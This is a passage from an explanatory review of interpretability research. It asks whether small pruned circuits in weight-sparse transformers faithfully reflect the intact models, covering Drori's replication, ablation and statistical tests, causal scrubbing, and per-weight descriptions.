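These results do not show that Gao and colleagues' circuits are artefacts, because Shen and colleagues' masks act on single weights, which gives the search many more on/off choices than a mask over nodes. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million weights but only 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. It is unclear whether the problem also arises with node masks that keep only a few dozen nodes in a trained language model.

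### A replication on natural-language tasks

Jacob Drori examined this in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication he published in February 2026 while on a fellowship at Anthropic. He trained dense and weight-sparse transformers on simple stories, followed Gao and colleagues' pruning method closely, and searched for circuits on three tasks:

- **Pronouns.** The prompt names a person and an action, and the model has to continue with "he" or "she". The names are five male and five female ones that are common in the training data.
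- **Simplified indirect object identification.** In a prompt such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model has to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name.
- **Question marks.** The model has to end a short sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller. Drori kept only sentences on which the dense model was already confident and correct, which may have favoured the dense model on this task.

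Drori measured size in nodes. Sparse weights automatically reduce the number of edges, but not the number of nodes, so his results on the first two tasks are better evidence than the sixteenfold difference in edges for the claim that sparse training gathers a behaviour into fewer parts. However, he tested only three tasks, and the gain was inconsistent on one of them.

Zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation, so Drori used it for the rest of the study. He later wrote that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, although even the simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes.

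The circuits also looked interpretable. In one circuit for the second task, an attention head attended mainly to the start of the sentence, where the first name is, and copied information about that name's gender to the end. It then lowered the score of the wrong pronoun. Drori then tested whether circuits like this matched the intact models.

### Where the circuits and the intact models disagree

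In one test, Drori replaced the pronoun task with a nonsense version in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a task loss below 0.05 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.95 on the correct word. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

The threefold difference suggests that the search benefits from a mechanism the model already has. But a circuit of 30 nodes on a task like this is no evidence of such a mechanism, since the search can build a circuit that size for a rule the model had no reason to learn.

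Researchers could learn more about the dense–sparse comparison by running the nonsense test on both kinds of model. A sparse model might have small circuits partly because pruning can more easily create new behaviours in it. If so, its circuits for nonsense tasks should also be much smaller than the dense model's. If its circuits are smaller only for real tasks, the difference is more likely to come from what the model learned.

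Drori's next test compared attention patterns. In the intact model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit for the pronoun task includes this head but none of its query or key channels, so in the pruned model the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because its value channels respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Their average over the whole prompt therefore carries mostly information about the name. A researcher who studied only the circuit would miss the step in which the intact model finds the name.

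Some nodes also changed their roles after pruning. In a circuit for the second task, one node detected the first name's gender and lowered the score of "him" when the name was female. In the intact model, the same node's activation at the last token didn't depend on the first name. A node in a circuit for the third task distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

A third node changed less. It was negative on female names in the pruned model and positive on male names in the intact one. Its value was higher for male names in both models, so it still separated the two groups.

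The last test used prompts that were not used in the search. For the second task, Drori pruned with prompts in which the two people had opposite genders. A model can get these prompts right by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. The second rule always fails when both people have the same gender.

The intact model, with a residual stream of 3,072 channels, was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it can't have relied only on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times with different starting masks and data orders, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of those 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts.

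The failed circuits may still reflect part of how the model works. The model was more accurate when the two rules agreed, which would make sense if it used the second rule to some extent. But a researcher who took one of these circuits as an explanation would predict almost complete failure on prompts where the model usually succeeds. Circuits from searches that differed only in their random starting values and data order would also lead to opposite predictions.

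Drori also ranked nodes by how much the intact model's loss rose when he ablated each one, then checked how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. Every circuit he examined scored poorly. He doubts this is a fair test, because the missing nodes often had activations with no clear meaning and may only keep the rest of the network in its normal range.

### How normalisation amplifies a weak signal

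Layer normalisation explains part of the problem, because it scales up the weaker residual stream that pruning leaves behind.

Suppose 100 nodes each write 0.1 towards the right answer, for a total signal of 10, and the stream has an overall size of 20. Normalisation divides the signal by that size, giving 0.5. A circuit with only 5 of those nodes writes a signal of 0.5. If pruning shrinks the stream to a size of 1, the normalised signal is still 0.5, the same as with all 100 nodes. If the size were held at 20, the normalised signal would be only 0.025.

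Drori prevented this by recording the sizes used for normalisation in the intact model and applying them to the pruned one. This method, called freezing layer norm, led to much larger circuits at the same loss, so the small circuits had depended heavily on amplification.

Freezing made the circuits generalise better to same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 channels, but worse in a model with 1,024 channels. Drori tuned the search once for each model and task and used those settings for all 100 runs, so the difference could come from lucky or unlucky settings. He still considers freezing the right choice in principle, though it does not solve the whole problem.

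Amplification can also bias a comparison, because it affects some models more than others. Zhang used Cohen's κ to measure how well circuits in vision transformers agreed with the full models they came from. With a limit on amplification, κ was 0.78 for the dense model and 0.74 for sparse models with 90% of their weights removed. Without the limit, κ fell to 0.63 for the dense model but only to 0.70 or 0.71 for the sparse models. A comparison without the limit can therefore make circuits in sparse models look smaller than they should.

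### Evidence that the circuits matter

Gao and colleagues also tested their circuits by ablating them and leaving the rest of the network intact. This severely damaged performance on the tasks, although the circuits contain only a tiny fraction of the nodes. Ablating an arbitrary selection of so few nodes would be unlikely to do this, so the circuits must include parts that the model needs.

They also checked some of their explanations in the unpruned model. Their circuit for counting nested brackets averages a signal over the whole context, so the signal should be weaker in longer lists. As they predicted, the unpruned model often failed to close long nested lists correctly. Dense models of similar capability made the same mistake. The prediction would probably have failed if the circuit existed only after pruning.

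This is strong evidence that one circuit is faithful, but Gao and colleagues chose that circuit for its apparent simplicity and edited it by hand. The result can't show that the unedited circuits used to calculate the average sizes are equally faithful.

The paper's general defence of mean ablation is that unusual activations rarely help a pruned model. This is plausible for a random set of deletions, but the search compares a vast number of sets and keeps the ones that help. Sets that help by producing unusual activations can therefore be rare and still determine the result.

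Drori used zero ablation in his tests, so they do not settle the dispute about mean ablation. Repeating the nonsense task and the same-gender test with mean ablation, which Gao and colleagues chose, would show whether it prevents these failures. Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, but says his results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising.

### Ablating the circuit and changing the prompts

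Ablating the circuit takes the least compute of the stricter checks, since it needs only one more evaluation of each circuit. But a circuit can pass while leaving out much of the mechanism. For example, Drori's pronoun circuit lacks the attention pattern, but ablating its value channels would probably still damage the intact model because they carry the name's gender, so the test would not detect the omission. A faithful circuit can also fail if backup parts take over when it is removed.

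The result also depends on the replacement values. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) found that when they took replacements from matched prompts, ablating the known circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 small did more damage than ablating the whole model. This did not happen when they used zeros. They conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

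In a more specific version of this check, Zhang removed 70% of a vision transformer's weights without retraining, then restored weights inside the circuit for one class of image. Across 100 classes, this reversed 93% of the total damage, measured by the drop in the log-probability of the right class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes reversed at most 42%. These circuits, which Zhang found with the limit on amplification, therefore contain much of what the model needs specifically for each class.

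Testing a circuit on new types of prompt can show that it follows the wrong rule. This requires no new search and little compute. The hard part is thinking of prompts for which plausible rules give different answers, and someone has to do this for each task. The prompts must differ in kind from those used in the search. For example, more opposite-gender sentences would not have exposed the circuits that failed in Drori's test.

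Running the search on nonsense tasks and on networks with random weights provides baselines for the search itself. If it finds an equally small circuit in either case, the measured size is little evidence of what the model learned. These baselines take much more computation because each needs its own search. Adding a nonsense version of each of Gao and colleagues' tasks would double their 5,120 pruning runs per model.

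### Statistical tests

Shi and colleagues developed tests for three properties that an ideal circuit should have:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt.
- **Independence.** When the circuit is ablated, the remaining network's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Every edge in the circuit should matter more than an edge that has no role in the task.

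The minimality test compares the circuit's edges with examples of unimportant edges. To create an example, Shi and colleagues add a random path through the model to the circuit. They then remove one of the new edges and measure how much the score changes. They repeat this many times and classify an original edge as unnecessary if removing it has too small an effect compared with these changes.

They applied the tests to six known circuits, in which edges are links between components.

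| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built into small transformers by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating earlier text | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing a function's documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a year with a larger number | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues removed about 20% of the edges from the circuit for indirect object identification, and about 50% from the circuit for years, with little effect on faithfulness. A published circuit can therefore be twice as large as necessary.

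These tests need many evaluations but no new searches. For the two circuits in GPT-2 small, Shi and colleagues used 10,000 random edges to test minimality. They also compared each circuit with 100 random circuits at a range of sizes, and found that both were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges.

However, a mechanism created by the search could pass both the minimality test and the comparison with random circuits. Every node in Drori's nonsense circuit might be necessary for the nonsense task, and the circuit would easily beat random ones because the search had optimised it. A fairer comparison is with circuits from an equally thorough search on a nonsense task. Running the equivalence test on new types of prompt could also expose the problem.

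### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a full explanation of a circuit, not just a list of its parts. Gao and colleagues describe two conditions the explanation has to meet. If it treats two values of a node as having the same meaning, swapping one for the other should not affect performance. If it treats a node as irrelevant, replacing the node's value with any value it takes on the training data should not affect performance either.

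For example, suppose we explain a neuron by saying that its activation is above some threshold exactly when the current token is a variable that contains a string. Any typical value above the threshold should then work equally well. If the model works only with one particular value, the neuron carries information that the explanation leaves out.

Gao and colleagues' circuits do not fully pass, because they meet the condition about equivalent values on only some tasks and had difficulty meeting the condition about irrelevant nodes. Gao and colleagues accept that full confidence in their circuits will require some version of causal scrubbing, but Drori suspects that causal scrubbing may be too strict.

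Running the full test on many models would take a lot of work, because someone has to write an explanation of every circuit. A program can check the condition about irrelevant nodes without an explanation, so this part of causal scrubbing would be practical for comparing circuit sizes. The circuits would probably be larger than under mean ablation.

### Random and adversarial ablation

Another way to stop a search from exploiting a particular set of deletions is to vary the set. Bushnaq and colleagues require a model to keep working when any combination of its unimportant parts is missing, including partial removals. For a circuit C in a network G, the analogous requirement is

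task loss(C ∪ R) ≤ ε for every R ⊆ G \ C

where R is the group of outside parts that stay active. The usual search checks only the case where R is empty.

In the earlier example, P and Q cancel on the word "is". A nonsense circuit that keeps P and depends on deleting Q would fail when R includes Q. On an ordinary task, if the extra 3 points changed the answer, a circuit that leaves out both nodes would fail whenever R includes only one of them. The search would then have to keep both, so this requirement can make faithful circuits larger too.

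If 1,000 nodes are outside the circuit, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible groups to remove, far too many to check. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore mix random removals with adversarial ones, which they find by repeatedly adjusting the removals to do as much damage as possible. Random removals add little computation to each training step, although the extra noise may make the search need more steps. Adversarial removals add much more, and with 20 adjustments per search step, the computation could rise by a factor of about 20.

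Bushnaq and colleagues tested the approach on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces and trained a second network to predict which pieces matter at each token. On average, about 205 of the nearly 10,000 pieces in use mattered at each token. They then let an adversary remove any of the other pieces and measured the KL divergence from the original model.

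| Adversarial steps | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

The model still produced partly sensible text after 20 steps, but a stronger adversary destroyed its behaviour, even though Bushnaq and colleagues had trained the pieces to withstand adversarial removal. Circuits from an ordinary search would probably do worse.

A circuit can be faithful without surviving every adversary. An adversary with enough freedom could combine small, irrelevant effects into a large disturbance, much as an ordinary search can combine deletions into a new mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this freedom in their evaluation by making the adversary use the same choices for all 128 text sequences in a batch. They write that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. A comparison of models would have to fix the adversary's strength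 as well as the target loss, since both affect circuit size.

### The comparison under stricter checks

No published study appears to have repeated Gao and colleagues' comparison of dense and sparse models with these checks. Drori proposes this as a next step, after researchers agree on a good measure of faithfulness and change the search to optimise for it.

Zhang's matched comparison of pruned vision transformers comes closest, and it found no reduction in nodes. In a test on 20 classes, Zhang also replaced deleted activations with values from other images. One 70% sparse model still had larger circuits than the dense model, and a 90% sparse one showed no clear difference. But Zhang pruned these models after training, so the results may not apply to models trained sparse.

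Yan and colleagues apply some of the checks to language models. They test both keeping and ablating each circuit on prompts not used to select its units, and repeat part of the evaluation with zero ablation. But their sparse units come from dense models, so this does not test the effect of sparse training either.

Researchers could repeat the original comparison without training new sparse models, since OpenAI has released the ones Gao and colleagues used. They could freeze layer norm, vary the deletions at random during the search, and add a nonsense version of each task for both the dense and the sparse model. Freezing layer norm made Drori's circuits much larger, so the sizes would probably rise for both models. The ratio of dense to sparse circuit size could rise or fall, depending on which model's circuits grew by the larger factor.

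## Ask whether a smaller circuit is easier to understand

Even if a circuit passes every check and the intact model really does use it, its small size indicates interpretability only if people find smaller circuits easier to explain. The most direct evidence on this comes from the three circuits that Gao and colleagues read by hand, all in weight-sparse models.

### Reading the string-closing circuit

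The circuit for closing a string is the favourable case, because Gao and colleagues could give every node and edge a role. In their prompts, the opening quote and the parenthesis before it form one token, `("` or `('`. The circuit works as follows:

1. The embedding encodes `('` in residual channel 205 and `("` in channel 207.
2. In the first MLP block, one neuron reads channel 205 and detects single quotes. Another reads channel 207 and detects double quotes.
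3. Both neurons write to two more channels. Channel 985 is positive after either kind of quote, so it marks where the string began. Channel 460 is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
4. An attention head in layer 10 uses channel 985 as its key and channel 460 as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies the quote's type.
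5. The head writes the type to channel 83, which raises the score of the matching closing token.

The 12 nodes labeled in Gao and colleagues' diagram are four channel reads, three channel writes, two neurons, and the head's query, key and value channels. The nine edges are two into the neurons, four out of them, two into the head and one out of it. Channels 985 and 460 each count twice, once as a write and once as a read, so OpenAI can describe the same circuit as using only five residual channels.

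Gao and colleagues also checked parts of this account on the model's whole training distribution. Fixing the query at a constant raised the average loss less than a fifth as much as setting it to zero, so a constant preserves most of the channel's benefit to the loss. Channel 83, which they picked as a good example, was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere.

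### Predicting failures from the bracket circuit

In the bracket-counting task, the model has to close a flat list with one square bracket and a nested list with two. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and a head in layer 2 adds these in a single value channel. The head's query is almost zero, so it attends equally to every token so far and writes the average to channel 1249. This average depends on what share of those tokens are opening brackets.

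A head in layer 4 then applies a threshold to this average. It has an attention sink, a learned score that competes with the tokens for attention. When the average is low, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head outputs almost nothing. Once the average is high enough, the head attends to the tokens and raises the score of the double closing bracket.

This method should fail in the following example, which uses invented numbers. Suppose the detector outputs 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.07.

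| Context | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Predicted ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | Single (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Double (right) |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | Single (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray opening bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Double (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues confirmed both kinds of failure. The errors on long lists, which dense models also made, followed the decline in channel 1249. In the other test, an unmatched opening bracket in a code comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets.

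These predictions are better evidence of understanding than the circuit's size, because nobody could have made them from the number of edges alone. The result in dense models is harder to interpret. Those models may average brackets in the same way, but a small model could also fail on a long list for other reasons.

### How much work the reading took

Gao and colleagues spent a researcher-day on each circuit, which included removing leftover nodes and testing their descriptions by patching activations. The string circuit took about as long as the more complicated ones, so effort did not clearly increase with size in this very small sample. The researchers did not read any dense circuits for comparison. A direct test would give people circuits of different sizes from both sparse and dense models, then score how well they predict each model's answers on new prompts.

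The researchers' confidence in their explanations varied more than the time they spent on them. They were confident about the string circuit and reasonably confident about the bracket circuit, but they only partly explained the third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. In that circuit, one attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program sets its value, and a later head uses the name to find that place and copy the type. OpenAI says circuits for such behaviours are harder to explain completely, although partial explanations can still predict what the model does.

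The bracket circuit also shows that parts can differ greatly in how much explanation they need. Gao and colleagues' simplified diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 MLP neurons in layer 7. These seem mostly to repeat or amplify signals already in the circuit. When the researchers replaced layer 3's contribution to channel 1249 in the unpruned model with a multiple of layer 2's, the loss rose by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the contribution. A similar replacement for the MLP raised the loss by 0.000058 nats, compared with 0.000269 for deletion.

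One sentence can therefore describe most of what these 59 parts do, but a program that measures circuit size would count each part separately. The researchers warn that merging parts in this way can hide superposition if the parts are not truly redundant.

A convincing description can also be incomplete. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori explained how one circuit tells "do you" from "you do". A value channel is positive for question words and negative for pronouns, and the attention head attends more to earlier tokens, so the word that comes first decides the result. But the head's preference for earlier tokens was only approximate, which made Drori suspect the explanation was missing something.

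### Small circuits made of busy parts

The edge count covers only connections between parts of the circuit. Those parts usually connect to the rest of the model too, and these connections matter for understanding what the parts do there. Gao and colleagues therefore reported the total number of edges for each circuit's main components.

| Circuit | Main components | Edges to the rest of the model | Could someone trace it without task prompts? |
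|---|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 4 | 41 | Probably |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 | Perhaps not |
| Counting brackets | 6 | 283 | Probably not |

The last column paraphrases the researchers' judgement. The string circuit uses 9 of its components' 41 edges, so even in the best case 78% of the connections are not part of the circuit. The bracket circuit's six channels have about 47 edges each, and the parts left out of the explanation add another 1,217.

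A small circuit can therefore consist of parts that also do many other things. Pruning hides this because it fixes the other inputs at their averages and tests only one task. A component circuit made of a few large blocks that every task uses has a similar problem, although here the parts are single neurons and channels. Reporting the total number of edges alongside the circuit's size would show how isolated a mechanism is, but a dense model would score badly almost by definition, since each of its neurons connects to nearly every channel.

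### When a node is more than an on–off switch

Another thing the count leaves out is how much information each node carries in its exact strength. Gao and colleagues' test with two-valued nodes, also called binarising, measures this. It replaces a node's activation x with one of two constants, ℓ and r:

binarised activation = ℓ if x < (ℓ + r)/2, and r otherwise

To choose starting values, the researchers tried cut-offs a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way between the node's lowest and highest activations. They averaged the activations on each side of the cut-off and kept the pair of averages that did the least damage. Training then gradually changed the original activations into the two-valued version. Since every circuit began at the same target loss, the loss afterwards showed how much the circuits depended on exact activation strengths.

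In the comparison of sparse models, lowering L0 at a fixed total size made circuits smaller but generally harder to binarise. For example, three on–off nodes can distinguish 2³ = 8 cases, and so can one node with eight levels. The single node makes a smaller circuit, but a reader has eight cases to explain either way.

The results were noisy, so they are at most weak evidence against circuit size. Binarising can also fail on a node that is easy to understand, because some patterns that can be described in a short sentence need more than two values. For example, one node in the bracket circuit has three values, for positions outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. Some attention keys also grow steadily through the prompt, which makes heads favour recent tokens.

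### Describing weights one at a time

Reading circuits by hand is too slow for comparing many models. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) automates a narrower test of whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters, across all kinds of text. The standard is that someone should be able to write a short program that correctly predicts when the weight matters. Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim set this standard early in the project, as Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*.

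The researchers set one weight to zero and record where in a large sample of text the model's predictions change most. A language model uses these places to write up to 100 candidate descriptions, each a small Python function that returns true or false for a position in the text. For example, a function might return true when the current word is "import" or "from".

The researchers then test each function f by restoring the weight only where f is true:

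recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored where f is true − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

They calculate a second score, called the inverse, by restoring the weight only where f is false. A weight counts as interpretable if one function has a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25. The function must be true at no more than half of all positions, which rules out trivial descriptions such as "always". A function that picked half the positions at random would score about 0.5 on both, so it would fail. They repeat the test on text that the language model never saw.

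They applied this to two sparse models, one from Gao and colleagues and one from Drori, and to two dense models, Drori's and Pythia-70m. In the July 2026 version, 12% to 31% of the sparse models' nonzero weights had a single short description that passed. In the dense models, a few percent did on one sample of new text, and almost none did after the researchers checked the scores on ten samples. The conference abstract gives higher figures, 17% to 35% for the sparse models and 5% to 9% for the dense ones.

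The ranking of the models is more reliable than the percentages. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same. The closest comparison is between Drori's two models, which were trained on the same stories. The text used for Gao and colleagues' model was probably a poor match for its training data, which OpenAI has not released. The model's loss on that text was 2.34 nats, while the models in the size-capability plot had pretraining losses of roughly 0.9 to 1.3.

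Part of the gap between sparse and dense models may come from describing weights one at a time. A dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so removing one often changes the loss too little to measure. That leaves little to describe, even if a group of those weights has a clear joint function. But weak effects probably don't explain the whole gap, because descriptions of the dense models' more influential weights also carried over less well to new text.

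Passing the test also doesn't fully explain a weight, because a description covers when the weight matters but not what it contributes. Most descriptions only check for particular tokens or their immediate neighbours, so some weights may fail because their role depends on longer context. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best description based only on the current token scored −0.98, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the description could also use up to eight previous tokens, the score rose to 0.83.

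The study also shows that a single node can have several roles. One neuron in Drori's sparse model seems to detect speech verbs such as "whispered" and "said". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and the 20 most influential fall into five groups, which respond to speech verbs, verbs of thought, "would" and "could", punctuation, and specific words such as "as". The neuron counts as one node in a circuit, whichever of these roles the task uses.

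These results suggest that training with sparse weights makes a model's individual connections easier to describe. Having fewer edges doesn't guarantee that a circuit is easier to interpret, since pruned vision transformers had circuits with fewer edges but didn't consistently improve on other measures of interpretability. The per-weight study also samples weights from the whole model, so it doesn't show what fraction of the weights in a pruned circuit have a short description. Running the same test on each circuit's edges would show how circuit size relates to how easily those weights can be described.
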